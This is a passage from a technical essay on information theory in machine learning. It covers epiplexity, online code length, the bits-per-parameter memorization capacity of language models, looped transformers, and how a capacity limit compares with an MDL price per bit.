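The same codes can measure a dataset instead of a network. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* considers every program that can assign probabilities to the data within a time limit T, and selects the one that minimizes

program length + expected data cost

The length of the selected program is the epiplexity of the data, and the number of bits needed to encode the data using that program is the time-bounded entropy. This is a two-part code with a limit on computation. Epiplexity is meant to capture the structure that a learner with limited computing power can extract, and time-bounded entropy measures whatever looks random to that learner.

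The time limit matters for data such as the output of a cryptographic random number generator. A short program and a short seed produce the whole sequence, so its Kolmogorov complexity is low. But no feasible computation can find the seed. The paper proves that such a sequence has nearly maximal time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity.

In practice, the researchers train networks of different sizes on different amounts of data, estimate each network's code length by one of the two methods above, and keep the shortest two-part code for a given amount of computation. In one experiment the data came from cellular automata, rows of 64 cells in which each cell changes according to its own state and its two neighbours'. The networks had to predict the row after 48 steps. Under rule 15 they learned the pattern quickly, so entropy and epiplexity were both low. Under rule 30 the loss did not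 fall, which means high entropy and no epiplexity. Under rule 54 the loss kept falling slowly, and the epiplexity was high.

Each of the three rules can be specified in eight bits, so the high epiplexity of rule 54 reflects how a network with limited computation has to predict it. Applying the rule 48 times takes more computation than the network has, so it presumably learns how the larger patterns move and collide. The researchers also trained a looped network that could work through the intermediate rows. With little computation, it did worse than the ordinary network. Beyond a certain budget, it produced a much shorter total code and the estimated epiplexity fell abruptly, probably because the network had learned the exact rule, though the researchers inferred this from the code lengths. Below that budget, a longer set of approximate rules gave a shorter total description than the compact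 exact algorithm.

Among the natural data, text had the highest epiplexity, followed by chess games and then small photographs. More than 99% of the information in the photographs was random detail.

### Does one pass minimize description length?

The summed loss of a single pass is a code length, but single-epoch training does not minimize it, even though training reduces the loss. The sender encodes each batch before the network takes a step on it, so the step can shorten the message only by improving predictions on later batches. Gradient descent chooses that step using the gradient of the current batch's loss, rather than the gradient of all the later losses, which minimizing the total would require.

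On fresh data, the gradient for a random batch is, on average, the gradient of the expected loss, so a step that helps with one batch usually helps a little with the next. But steps that each lower the loss right away do not necessarily give the smallest total loss. Cutting the step size early in a run often makes the loss drop quickly, which shortens the code for the next few batches, but slower progress afterwards can make the whole message longer.

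Suppose two learners see multiplication questions with 20-bit answers, and no question appears twice. One stores every answer but still needs 20 bits to encode each new one, so its message for n answers takes 20n bits. The other works out the general procedure after 200 answers and makes no mistakes from then on, so its message stops growing at 4,000 bits. The online code length distinguishes the two learners even if both have zero loss on past questions. But it measures the learners and doesn't add anything to the gradient that trains them. On question 150, storing the answer and moving towards the procedure might reduce the current loss equally, and the gradient has no separate term for the bits saved from question 201 onwards.

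The length of the online code, like the training loss, depends only on the network's predictions, not on how compactly the weights produce them. A network can shorten the code only by predicting better or by learning to predict well sooner.

Gradient descent does not minimize code length when it updates the weights within a run, but people can select for shorter codes by comparing runs. An engineer who tries 16 learning rates and keeps the one whose loss falls fastest is choosing a learner with a short online code. Specifying the chosen rate adds only 4 bits to the message, and the possible savings are much larger. Blier and Ollivier found that adding data augmentation and batch normalization to the same architecture shortened its code for CIFAR-10. Over years of such choices, the field has presumably moved towards architectures and settings that learn from fewer examples.

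The ranking of models also depends on how many images they have seen when the engineer compares them. The network that ended with the shortest code for CIFAR-10 took 1,000 images to bring its code length per label below that of uniform guessing, and 5,000 to do the same for its cumulative code length. A comparison of total code lengths at 3,000 images would therefore have ranked it below uniform guessing.

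### What a short online code guarantees

A short online code directly guarantees good average prediction on unseen data over the run. The network encodes each item before training on it, so the average code length per item is the average loss on unseen data. If the items are drawn independently from one source, a checkpoint picked at random from the run has this same expected loss on a new item.

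Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) prove in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* that a small regret can also imply a short description of the final weights, for a particular kind of description. The description length is −log2 q, where q is the probability of getting those weights when the same training procedure is run on the same inputs with labels drawn afresh from their true distribution. With deterministic training, the expected regret is at least the average of this length. With random training, a bits-back correction removes the part of the description that only records the random choices.

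This code is tailored to the training procedure, and nobody could write it down for a real network. It is also quite different from a code that favours short algorithms, because it would assign a description length of zero to an enormous lookup table if the procedure returned that same table whatever the labels were.

The theorem also requires the trained network to give the training labels at least as much probability as someone could assign them from the weights alone. Yang and colleagues expect this to hold for networks that fit their training data closely, but say it can fail with underfitting or strong memorization. They have no way to check it directly. Language models never come close to zero loss on their training text, so it is unclear whether the theorem applies to them.

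In experiments on 540 image classifiers, the regret had a correlation of 0.92 with the gap between test loss and training loss on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.25 for an earlier estimate of the information in the weights. Some of the regret's correlation follows from how the two quantities are defined, because the regret and the gap both subtract the final training loss, and the online code length is a sum of losses on images the network has not seen. On CIFAR-100, three badly underfitted networks had negative regrets, which cannot be upper bounds on a description length.

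Yang and colleagues also derive a bound on the test error, but the published version is too loose to exclude any test error rate. For m training items and n test items, the bound includes a penalty for specifying which of the m + n items were in the training set, and that penalty alone is large enough to allow a mistake on every test item.

Qiu and colleagues' code gives a more useful guarantee because it is a valid description of one particular model. They put its length into a standard theorem that bounds a model's expected loss by its training loss plus a penalty that rises with the code length per training token. For compute-optimal language models, the bound became tighter as the models grew. When they trained repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens, the bound was tightest at around one epoch. Further passes kept reducing the training loss, but the penalty rose faster than the loss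 fell.

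## How much information the weights can hold

A 16-bit weight has a nominal size of 16 bits, the space it takes up on disk regardless of training. Training may store much less information in the weight, because changing its last few digits hardly affects the predictions, so gradient descent gets little signal for setting them. A network's capacity is the most information that researchers find a network of its size can store with a given training procedure. A particular trained network may use only part of its capacity.

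The gap between capacity and use can be enormous. Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, trained 2.2 million extra weights on top of a frozen language model to do three-digit addition. At the 2 bits per weight that similar add-ons can store, these could hold over 4 million bits. After supervised training on 2,000 examples, they held about 193 bits specific to those examples. (That leaves out whatever they had learned about addition in general.)

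### Capacity on random strings

Capacity is hard to measure on ordinary text because a network can predict a sentence for two reasons. It may have stored the sentence, or it may have learned enough about English and the world to guess it. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, separate the two with a reference model, which stands for general knowledge of how such data arises. For an item x, the calculation is

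unintended memorization = max(0, L(x | reference) − L(x | trained network))

where L is a code length in bits. If the reference needs 100 bits to encode a sentence and the trained network needs 60, the network holds 40 bits about that sentence in particular. Whatever else the weights hold about the data counts as generalization. The split depends on the choice of reference, since a weaker one would need more bits and some general knowledge would then count as memorization.

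Random strings avoid this problem. If every token is an independent, uniform draw, there is no rule to learn, and the right baseline is a uniform guess. A string of 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048 then takes 64 × 11 = 704 bits. If a trained network can encode it in 104 bits, the weights must hold the other 600.

Morris and colleagues trained GPT-style transformers on larger and larger sets of random strings. The total information they stored grew with the set at first, then levelled off at the networks' capacity, about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, a network with a million parameters can hold the equivalent of about 5,100 of the 704-bit strings, even if it trains on 20,000.

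Doubling the precision of the weights from 16 to 32 bits raised the average capacity only slightly, from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter. Individual networks ranged from 2.86 to 4.23.

These figures are lower bounds, because gradient descent may have missed better settings of the weights. When Tan and colleagues repeated the measurement by fine-tuning all the weights of a 2.2-million-parameter network, longer training raised the result from 3.04 bits per parameter after 16,000 steps to 3.62 after 64,000 and 3.95 after 256,000. By then each doubling of the training time added only a few percent.

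### What happens with real text

On text, unintended memorization also grows with the dataset until the network reaches its capacity. As the dataset grows further, unintended memorization falls rather than levelling off, and generalization increases.

Morris and colleagues also found double descent, a pattern in which test loss falls, rises and then falls again. The second fall began at about the point where the information in the dataset exceeded the network's capacity. They suggest "one theory" for this, that a network that can't store each example separately has to share information between examples, which leads it to generalize.

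The timing fits that theory but doesn't show that the limit caused the generalization. A larger dataset leaves less capacity per example, but it also contains more evidence about the patterns in the language, which would help even a learner with unlimited storage. If the number of training steps stays the same, the model also trains on each example fewer times and has less opportunity to memorize it. An experiment has to separate these effects. Song and Ye (2026) try to do this with small arithmetic transformers in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*

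Double descent is even weaker evidence, because it also appeared with random strings. Random strings have no general rule to find, so no network can predict unseen random tokens better than uniform guessing. The second fall in test loss on these strings can therefore only mean that the network was making fewer confident wrong predictions.

*How much can language models memorize?* originally used the term "grokking" in its abstract for what begins when capacity is full. Grokking usually means that a single network starts to generalize long after it has fitted its training data, whereas this result compares networks trained on datasets of different sizes. The abstract of the 2026 conference version drops the term and describes only a decrease in memorization as models begin to generalize.

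### Two bits per parameter for facts

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured capacity with invented biographies. Each person had a random birth date, birth city, university, major and employer, which together carry about 47 bits. The sentences changed from one exposure to the next, so the network had to store the facts rather than one fixed wording. They used the network's loss on names and attributes to calculate the minimum number of bits its weights must contain.

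After 1,000 exposures to each fact, the networks stored about 2 bits per parameter across a wide range of widths and depths. A network with 100 million parameters could therefore hold the biographies of roughly four million people.

The difference from 3.6 is not necessarily a contradiction. A network that stores facts must also learn the sentences they appear in and recognize a person in varied wording, and the two groups trained their networks differently. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) treats the two results as a range of 2 to 4 bits. Even that range is too narrow for some conditions:

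| Measurement | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues, random strings, 16-bit weights | 3.51 |
| Morris and colleagues, random strings, 32-bit weights | 3.83 |
| Tan and colleagues, random strings, all weights trained | 3.95 |
| Tan and colleagues, random strings, small added weight matrices | 2.0 to 3.4 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li, facts, 1,000 exposures | 2 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li, facts, 100 exposures | 1 |
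| Allen-Zhu and Li, facts, weights rounded to 4 bits after training | 0.7 |

Song and Ye got only 0.785 bits per parameter for their arithmetic transformers, using an adapted version of the random-data method.

Part of the variation comes from how often a fact appears in training. A fact that appears 100 times leaves less in the weights than one that appears 1,000 times, so a network can have unused capacity and still fail to store something rare. The rounding result is more surprising, because 4 bits per weight should be ample room for 2 bits of information. Rounding to 8 bits did no measurable damage, but rounding to 4 bits did, because training had spread the information over the weights in a form that needed finer precision. The size of the weights in bits is therefore only an upper limit on how much information they hold.

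How much a weight stores also depends on where it is in the network. Tan and colleagues trained small added matrices, called LoRA adapters, while keeping the original network frozen. About 37,000 adapter weights stored 3.06 bits each in the feed-forward layers, which process each position separately, but only 2.03 bits each in the attention layers, which move information between positions.

Fixing the scale of a network's output scores can also waste most of the capacity. Tan and colleagues attached an adapter to a frozen network with random weights and measured only 0.71 bits per parameter. The frozen output layer could give the correct token a score of at most about 3.8, while the other 2,047 tokens stayed near zero. Since e^3.8 is about 45, the correct token's probability could not exceed 45/(45 + 2,047), or about 2%. Encoding a token with that probability takes about 5.5 bits, so the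 adapter could save at most about half of the token's 11 bits. Adding one trainable number to scale the scores raised the measured capacity to 3.23 bits per parameter.

Limited capacity evidently doesn't guarantee that training will store the most useful information. Allen-Zhu and Li mixed useful biographies with seven times as many tokens of junk. With 100 exposures to each useful fact, the network stored about 20 times less useful information than it did without the junk. Even with 1,000 exposures, it stored about 1.3 times less than a network that had 100 exposures and no junk. Adding a special token to the start of the useful text reduced the loss at 100 exposures from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2, which means much of the original loss came from how the network learned and not from a shortage of weights.

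### Eight billion parameters and fifteen trillion tokens

At 3.6 bits per parameter, a language model with 8 billion parameters has a capacity of

8 × 10^9 × 3.6 ≈ 29 billion bits

or 3.6 gigabytes. Stored as 32-bit numbers, the same weights take up 32 gigabytes.

Morris and colleagues compare such a model with a training corpus of 15 trillion tokens, which they estimate at about 7 terabytes. The corpus is about 1,900 times the model's capacity, so the model can hold only about 0.002 bits per token. The 7-terabyte estimate seems low, since it allows less than half a byte per token and ordinary text takes several, but a higher estimate would only widen the gap between corpus size and capacity.

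Text is redundant, so the raw size of the corpus exaggerates what a network would have to store to reproduce it. The scaling law's irreducible loss gives a fairer estimate. With the corrected constants, this loss is 1.82 nats, or 2.6 bits, per token. If that held for this corpus, encoding the text with an ideal predictor would still take 39 trillion bits, about 1,400 times the network's capacity.

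Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that the English Wikipedia and English textbooks together contain fewer than 14 billion bits of knowledge, which a 7-billion-parameter model could hold at 2 bits per parameter. They believe, but did not measure, that the 20.5 billion words in these sources contain less than 0.7 bits of knowledge each. If they are right, the capacity limit rules out storing the whole corpus word for word but leaves room for a very large table of facts.

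The loss curve of such a model can't be used to work out how much of its capacity is filled. The regret formula from the previous section overstates how much information small networks hold after long training runs, and for this model it gives an impossible 49 bits per parameter. The argument by Finzi and colleagues that large networks fill less of their capacity does not settle the question either, because it assumes about 20 tokens per parameter and this model is trained on almost 1,900.

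### What a weight budget counts

Capacity in bits is only one way to describe what fits in a network. A network has a limited number of weights, and a general rule may use many of them even if a short program could express it.

Long multiplication repeats the same few steps. A program for it contains those steps once, plus an instruction to repeat them. An ordinary transformer runs each of its layers once, in order, with different weights in every layer. To carry out the same operation ten times in succession, it needs ten copies of that operation in its weights, an arrangement programmers call unrolling the loop.

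As an invented example, suppose a calculation repeats one step ten times, and the step takes 500 weights. The whole procedure takes about 500 weights if the repetitions share them, and 5,000 if it is unrolled. A table of 1,000 seven-bit answers takes about 1,900 weights at 3.6 bits per weight. A network limited to 3,000 weights could therefore hold either the table or the looped procedure, but not the unrolled one. Without weight sharing, only the table would fit, although the procedure has the shorter program.

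When a network contains several copies of the same weights, a count of weights includes every copy, but a description-length penalty need not add the full length of each one if its code can express repetition.

Ordinary transformers apply the same weights at every position in the text and again for each token they generate, so a written chain of reasoning can work as a loop. But they use different weights for each successive step of computation on a single token. Looped transformers share weights across these steps by running one block of layers several times, feeding its output back in as input. *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025) proves that a looped transformer can simulate an ordinary one that has only a few distinct layers, with a small increase in size.

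### Stored facts and reasoning in looped transformers

Looping, or running a network's layers more than once, adds computation without adding weights, so researchers can test what each contributes. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) trained small GPT-2-style networks on invented biographies with 1,000 exposures. Networks that ran their layers four times stored about 2 bits per parameter, the same as networks of equal size that ran them once.

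The same paper then tested calculation with nested arithmetic expressions modulo 23. The network had to answer without writing out intermediate steps. The columns show accuracy in percent at three maximum expression lengths.

| Network | Length 10 | Length 16 | Length 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 layers, run once | 93.6 | 94.4 | 34.8 |
| 2 layers, run once | 21.5 | 8.4 | 7.5 |
| 2 layers, run 6 times | 98.1 | 96.3 | 78.0 |
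| 3 layers, run once | 75.4 | 29.8 | 11.0 |
| 3 layers, run 4 times | 97.9 | 95.8 | 92.2 |
| 6 layers, run once | 84.7 | 59.5 | 20.0 |
| 6 layers, run twice | 93.4 | 88.5 | 35.1 |

Every looped network here performs as many layer computations as the 12-layer one. The three-layer network did far better than the 12-layer one on the longest expressions, with a quarter of the layers. A likely reason is that it had to learn each operation only once, though the training budget was fixed, and the 12-layer network might have caught up with more training. *CHASE* (2026) found the same advantage in Mamba, an architecture without attention, where four layers run six times beat 24 separate layers on a version of this task. Both results come from nested arithmetic, which suits a loop unusually well.

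Answering questions that chain facts together requires both storage and calculation. To name the teacher of A's instructor, a network has to look up the instructor, then look up that person's teacher. In an ordinary transformer, the second lookup happens in later layers, so a fact that might be needed at either stage may have to be stored twice. A looped network can reuse the same weights for both lookups. In *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, looped networks learned to answer three-step questions from fewer distinct examples than ordinary networks of equal size.

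A looped transformer can take several passes to retrieve a stored fact. In *When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?*, Massoli, Padrés Masdemont and colleagues (2026) trained small decoders to read the answer from a network's internal state after each pass. In four-pass networks that had learned 20,000 biographies, the readable information reached 95% of its final level about halfway through. With 100,000 biographies, reaching 95% took almost all four passes, although the final level was nearly the same. The delay came from the training method. When Massoli and colleagues trained the network to answer after every pass, with a separate output for each, nearly all the information was readable after the first pass.

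Ordinary language data gives a similar but less clear division. *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?* (Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis, 2026) fitted a scaling law to 116 training runs and found that running a block r times multiplies its effective parameter count by r^0.46, so four passes multiply it by about 1.9. A looped model with 410 million parameters performs about as well as an ordinary model with 580 million, but takes as much compute to train as an ordinary model with a billion.

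They then trained two larger models of equal width and effective depth on 47 billion tokens. The looped model had about 40% as many parameters as the other. Its loss was 0.081 nats higher on factual questions, 0.028 nats higher on arithmetic word problems, and about equal on simple reasoning tasks. These results come from a single pair of runs. In *Closing the Loop* (2026), a looped model beat an ordinary model of equal size on all 12 benchmarks. It still trailed a 3.9-billion-parameter model that used as much computation per token as three passes of the looped model, mostly on knowledge and common sense.

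One of Schwethelm and colleagues' results doesn't fit the simple view that looping improves reasoning but does not affect knowledge. When they refitted the law to losses on factual questions, the exponent was 0.58. It should have been near zero if those losses depended only on the number of stored bits and looping added none. But the questions also require a network to interpret the wording and retrieve the right fact, and models trained on ordinary text may not have filled their capacity. Benchmarks of factual knowledge are therefore a poor substitute for a measurement in bits.

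Extra passes cannot replace weights indefinitely, either. *Scaling Laws for Looped Mixture of Experts* (2026) compared two kinds of law. In one kind, the effective parameter count grows without bound as passes are added, and in the other it levels off. When fitted to runs with up to eight passes, the law with a ceiling gave the best predictions for held-out runs, including runs with 16 passes.

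## How a capacity limit differs from a price per bit

A capacity limit and a charge on description length define two different optimization problems. Under a limit of C bits, the problem is to

minimize L(D|H) subject to L(H) ≤ C

and under a price of λ per bit, it is to

minimize L(D|H) + λL(H)

Suppose two networks predict equally well, and their weights take 1,000 and 9,000 bits to describe. A capacity limit of C = 10,000 bits gives no reason to prefer either network. A penalty of λ per bit makes the total 8,000λ bits higher for the network with the longer description.

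Treating a network's capacity as the limit C is an idealization. L(H) is the length of H under an agreed code, but a network is limited by its number of weights, and a rule with a short program may still need many weights.

### The best fit at each model length

Both problems have solutions on the same curve, which plots the lowest possible data cost against the length of the model. Andrey Kolmogorov proposed this curve in 1974, in an abstract of a few lines, and Vereshchagin and Vitányi, in *Kolmogorov's Structure Functions and Model Selection*, worked out its properties. Kolmogorov's models are finite sets of binary strings. To describe a string x, the sender first transmits a program that lists the members of some set S containing x. The sender then transmits the position of x in the list, which takes log2 |S| bits. The length of the program is the parameter cost, and the length of the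 position is the data cost. The structure function gives the lowest data cost for each limit α on the program:

h(α) = min log2 |S|, over sets S that contain x and have a program of at most α bits

The earlier sequence, x, has 10,000 digits, of which 2,000 are 1s. A very short program can list all sequences of that length, and the position of x in the list then takes 10,000 bits. With about 13 more bits, the program can specify the number of 1s. The list then contains only sequences with exactly 2,000 1s, and the position takes about 7,213 bits. If the order of the digits is random, there is no more structure to find. An extra bit in the program can still specify which half of the list contains x, but this shortens the position by only one bit. So the curve drops steeply at first and then falls by one bit for each bit added, until the program contains the whole sequence.

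The corner between the two stretches marks the shortest model that captures all the structure in the data, and any bits beyond it describe noise. A limit of 5,000 bits would not exclude that noise, because storing it still shortens the encoding of the data given the model. The best fit under the limit would therefore use all 5,000 bits, nearly all of them to store noise.

Vereshchagin and Vitányi also prove that, at each limit, the set in which x can be identified with the fewest bits is the best available explanation, in the sense that x is as typical a member of it as possible. This holds up to an error that grows with the logarithm of the length of x. *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* adds that it holds for each individual string, even if the process that produced the string is not among the models. As with Kolmogorov complexity, no algorithm can compute the curve exactly.

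### The slope of the curve

The marginal value of capacity is how much one more bit would lower the data cost, which is the steepness of the curve at C. In constrained optimization, this is the Lagrange multiplier of the limit. If the curve is convex, meaning it gets flatter from left to right, a price λ equal to the steepness at C leads to the same model as the limit. At that price, one more bit would lower the data cost by exactly as much as it raises the parameter cost. If more capacity would not lower the data cost, the equivalent price is zero.

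For the 10,000 digits, any price per bit slightly above 1 leads to the model at the corner, and any price below 1 leads to storing the whole sequence. A price of exactly 1 gives the idealized form of MDL that Grünwald describes, and every model from the corner onwards then has the same total length.

The two problems can have different solutions when the curve is not convex. Suppose a sender has 1,000 multiplication answers of 20 bits each, and three ways to describe them. The general procedure takes 2,000 bits, as in the earlier example. A set of heuristics takes 1,500 bits and leaves 12 bits to send for each answer.

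| | Parameter cost | Data cost | Total at λ = 5 | Total at λ = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 0 | 20,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Heuristics | 1,500 | 12,000 | 19,500 | 30,000 |
| General procedure | 2,000 | 0 | 10,000 | 24,000 |

The heuristics don't have the lowest total at any price per bit. The procedure has the lowest total when the price is below 10, and having no model is better when it is above 10. But under a limit of 1,800 bits, the heuristics are the best solution because the procedure doesn't fit.

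On a graph of data cost against parameter cost, all models with the same total lie on a straight line with slope −λ. To find the lowest total, we move that line up from below until it touches a model. It can touch only models on the lower convex hull, the shape of a string pulled tight underneath all the points. The heuristics lie above the segment that joins the other two models, so the line never reaches them. Vereshchagin and Vitányi show that real data can have gaps of this kind. The structure function can have practically any shape, as long as it falls by at least one bit for each bit added, and a tiny increase in the limit can turn a poor best fit into a perfect one.

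A tight capacity limit does not always favour general rules. If a network is slightly too small to represent the rule, its best solution may be a set of heuristics that would not be optimal under any penalty per bit.

### Choosing among perfect fits

Training data often allows many perfect fits, and a learner could choose a fit in at least three ways. It could accept any perfect fit that the network can hold, which is all that a capacity limit alone provides. It could look for the shortest perfect fit. Or it could minimize the priced total, which may mean leaving some training items wrong when correcting them adds less to the total than storing them.

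How much does it matter that the limit has no preference for short solutions? Harel, Hoza and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Tempered Overfitting of Minimal Nets and Typical Nets*, compared the smallest perfectly fitting network with one picked at random from all the weight settings that fit perfectly. In their setup, a small "teacher" network labels the data with 0s and 1s, and chance then flips a fraction ε of the labels. Both kinds of network have to reproduce the flipped labels as well. If the flips are independent of the inputs, the error on new noisy labels approaches

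2ε(1 − ε)

for both kinds as the training set grows. With 10% of labels flipped, that is 18%, whereas the teacher itself would be wrong on 10%. Put differently, either network disagrees with the teacher on about a tenth of new inputs.

The random network does as well as the smallest one even though it may have far more weights than there are training items. The proof works because a large network can compute a small solution with some of its units and switch off the rest, whose incoming weights can then take any value. Small solutions therefore make up a large enough share of all the perfectly fitting weight settings that a random choice is likely to generalize well. Harel and colleagues cite an earlier proof that, without label noise, randomly chosen networks that fit the data perfectly generalize well when a narrow teacher exists.

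This weakens the claim that training needs an explicit preference for short solutions. But the theorem only covers networks with at least 16 layers and weights of 0 or 1, whose width grows faster than the 3/4 power of the number of training items. Gradient descent also does not pick weight settings at random. A random choice usually gives a typical perfect fit, while a capacity limit alone allows any perfect fit, including the worst.

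### Division modulo 113

Modular division illustrates the difference. Arithmetic modulo 113 uses only the numbers 0 to 112, and counting returns to 0 after 112. Dividing 3 by 2 gives 58, because 2 × 58 = 116, which is 3 more than 113. There are 113 × 112 = 12,656 possible division problems, since the divisor cannot be 0. If half of them are training data, a network has 6,328 answers to fit.

Song and Ye treat each answer as a choice among 115 tokens (the 113 numbers, the operation symbol and the equals sign). A random choice among 115 takes log2 115 ≈ 6.85 bits, so a table of the training answers takes about 43,300 bits. At the 0.785 bits per parameter they measured, a network needs about 55,000 parameters to store this table.

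The length of the rule depends on the language used to describe it. The Python expression `a*pow(b,-1,113)%113` computes any answer and is 19 characters long, or 152 bits at 8 bits per character. But a network can't run Python, so a language that describes its weights is more relevant. If that language uses the same number of bits for every weight in use, the rule has the shorter description only if it needs fewer than the 55,000 weights the table needs. Song and Ye leave the length of the rule outside the scope of their paper, so it is an assumption that the rule is shorter. The calculations below use Python for the rule and 6.85 bits per answer for the table.

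Below 55,000 parameters the table does not fit, so a network that holds as much of it as possible still gets some training answers wrong. The rule, if the network has room for it, gets them all right. Above 55,000 parameters, both solutions can reach zero training loss. This is how large the rule's advantage is at each size, in bits:

| Parameters | Advantage from the limit alone | Advantage at a price of 1 |
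|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 27,600 | 43,200 |
| 50,000 | 4,100 | 43,200 |
| 60,000 | 0 | 43,200 |
| 1,000,000 | 0 | 43,200 |

The limit has no sharp effect at 55,000 parameters. A network with 50,000 can store about 91% of the training answers, so the table's loss gets close to the rule's well before the whole table fits. At a price of 1, the size of the network makes no difference, because each bit in the table saves only one bit in encoding the data. Even a price of 0.001 would favour the rule over the full table by 43 bits, although an advantage that small might have no practical effect on training.

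Under a capacity limit, a network with a million parameters could also store the complete table while computing every answer with the rule, and its training loss would be the same as with the rule alone. With a penalty per bit, the unnecessary table would add 43,300λ bits to the total.

### What one more parameter is worth

For a language model, the scaling law gives an estimate of the marginal value of capacity. The derivative of its approximation term, A/N^α, with respect to N, multiplied by the number of training tokens D, gives the total data cost that one more parameter would save:

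D · αA / N^(α+1) nats

The table applies this formula with the corrected constants from Besiroglu and colleagues. Its values are calculated from the fitted law, not measured. The last two columns divide the saving by the two main estimates of how many bits a parameter can hold.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Bits saved by one more parameter | Per bit of capacity, at 3.6 bits per parameter | Per bit of capacity, at 2 bits per parameter |
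|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 3.6 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| 70 billion (Chinchilla) | 1.4 trillion | 0.82 | 0.23 | 0.41 |
| 8 billion | 15 trillion | 163 | 45 | 82 |

For Chinchilla, another bit of capacity would shorten the encoded data by less than half a bit, so it would not be worth adding at the standard price of 1 per stored bit. If every parameter is charged at its full capacity, the best size for 1.4 trillion tokens is only about 23 to 36 billion parameters. For the network with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, another bit would shorten the encoded data by dozens of bits, and the best size at a price of 1 is about 135 to 210 billion parameters. The older constants of Hoffmann and colleagues give almost the same values per parameter, 0.82 and 161 bits.

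At the compute-optimal ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter, the marginal value of a parameter falls as 1/N^α as the number of parameters N grows, and would be about 0.3 bits at a trillion parameters. Capacity is therefore most valuable in small networks trained for a long time. Many developers now build models this way to keep running costs low.

The estimate has several weaknesses. The law doesn't separate a parameter's contribution to storage from its contribution to computation. It describes the networks that training produced rather than the best possible ones, so its slope need not match that of the structure function. Both larger training runs lie outside the range of the original experiments, which used at most 500 billion tokens. Networks may also store less than their capacity. At the 1 bit per parameter that Qiu and colleagues found for compute-optimal models, Chinchilla saves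 0.82 bits for each bit stored, which is much closer to one-for-one.

### What fills a limited capacity

When capacity is scarce, a network reaches the lowest loss by storing whatever shortens the encoded data most per bit of storage, which may be a specific fact rather than a general rule. A fact that appears 1,000 times in the training text saves 1,000 bits per bit stored. The 2,000-bit multiplication procedure saves 20 bits on each question. If the text contains 50,000 such questions, the procedure saves a million bits, or 500 per bit stored, so storing the fact is the better use of capacity. The procedure is the better use only if there are more than 100,000 questions.

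*Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (Gu, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) treats the training of a language model as a fractional knapsack problem. The problem is to fill a bag of limited size with divisible goods so that their total value is as high as possible. The solution is to add goods in order of value per unit of space, highest first, until the bag is full.

Their ideal learner has the lowest expected loss that is possible with M bits of information about the world. If all the data consists of random facts, each of which comes up with frequency p, that loss is

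constant + p · max(total information in the facts − M, 0)

so each bit of capacity lowers the loss by p until every fact is stored. The outcome changes when the facts make up only a small part of a large body of web text. A small network can lower its loss more by using all its capacity on the web text. As the network grows, the marginal value of capacity for web text falls, and at some size it drops below the value of the facts. Only then should the learner start to store them. If the web loss follows a power law with exponent α, a fact is worth storing once its frequency in the training data exceeds a threshold proportional to

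1 / M^(α+1)

Gu and colleagues tested this by mixing 320,000 invented biographies into web text and training networks with 70 million parameters on 32 billion tokens of the mixture. When the biographies made up 25% or less of the text, the networks recalled almost nothing from them. Accuracy improved steadily only when the share was above 30%. At a share of 20%, accuracy stayed near zero even after 512 billion tokens, when each biography had appeared about 3,000 times.

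Those biographies would easily have fitted on their own. At roughly 47 bits each, the figure from Allen-Zhu and Li's similar dataset, they contain about 15 million bits, while 70 million parameters can hold 140 million bits at 2 bits per parameter. The failure is therefore consistent with the web text taking up the capacity. But a smaller share of biographies also means more training steps on other material between repeats of the same biography, and those steps could overwrite what the network had begun to store.

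A more specific test compared the threshold frequency across network sizes. The web loss had an exponent of about 0.283, so the theory predicted that the threshold would fall with an exponent of 1.283. The measured exponent was 1.152, which is fairly close. An explanation based only on forgetting would not obviously predict this relationship between the two exponents.

The theory also led to the counterintuitive but successful approach of discarding some of the facts. A 410-million-parameter network trained on 1.28 million biographies had near-zero accuracy. When Gu and colleagues kept only 56% of the biographies, each one appeared more often, and accuracy rose to about 40%. When they kept 62.5%, accuracy stayed near zero.

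Skills can have thresholds too. In a collection of mathematical web pages, Gu and colleagues replaced the documents about slopes with worked examples of finding the slope between two points. Accuracy on new questions again stayed low until the network or the share of mathematical text was large enough. There were about 99 million possible questions, so the networks presumably did not memorize the answers. However, the accuracy scores do not show whether they learned the general procedure or a set of heuristics.

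A general procedure may also be harder to fit within a fixed capacity than a collection of facts, because half of a multiplication procedure may be useless, while half of the biographies are half as useful as all of them. Gu and colleagues' curve is always convex because their learner minimizes the average loss over many possible worlds and can make random choices. For a single dataset and an indivisible procedure, the curve can have gaps, and taking whatever saves the most per bit is then not guaranteed to give the best result.

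A penalty per bit sets the same threshold for storing a fact at every network size. At λ = 1, a fact only has to recur in the data to meet it. Under a capacity limit, the threshold depends on what else there is to store. The scaling-law estimate for the 8-billion-parameter network implies that a fact would have to appear about 45 to 80 times in 15 trillion tokens to be worth storing.

### The right price when labels are noisy

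A price of 1 can be too low for good prediction. In *Quantifying Overfitting along the Regularization Path for Two-Part-Code MDL in Supervised Classification*, Zhu and Srebro work out how much error each price can lead to. They consider a learner that chooses a classifier for yes-or-no labels by minimizing λ times its code length plus the number of bits needed to list its errors on the training data. Suppose that the code contains a simple classifier with an error rate of L\*. For prices up to 1, the learner's error rate on new data can approach, in the worst case and with unlimited training data,

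1 − 2^(−H(L\*)/λ)

where H(L\*) is the entropy, in bits, of an event with probability L\*. A longer formula covers higher prices. If the simple classifier is wrong on 10% of cases, these are the worst-case error rates that the two formulas give:

| Price λ | Worst-case error rate |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 73% |
| 0.5 | 48% |
| 1 | 28% |
| 2 | 17% |
| 10 | 11% |

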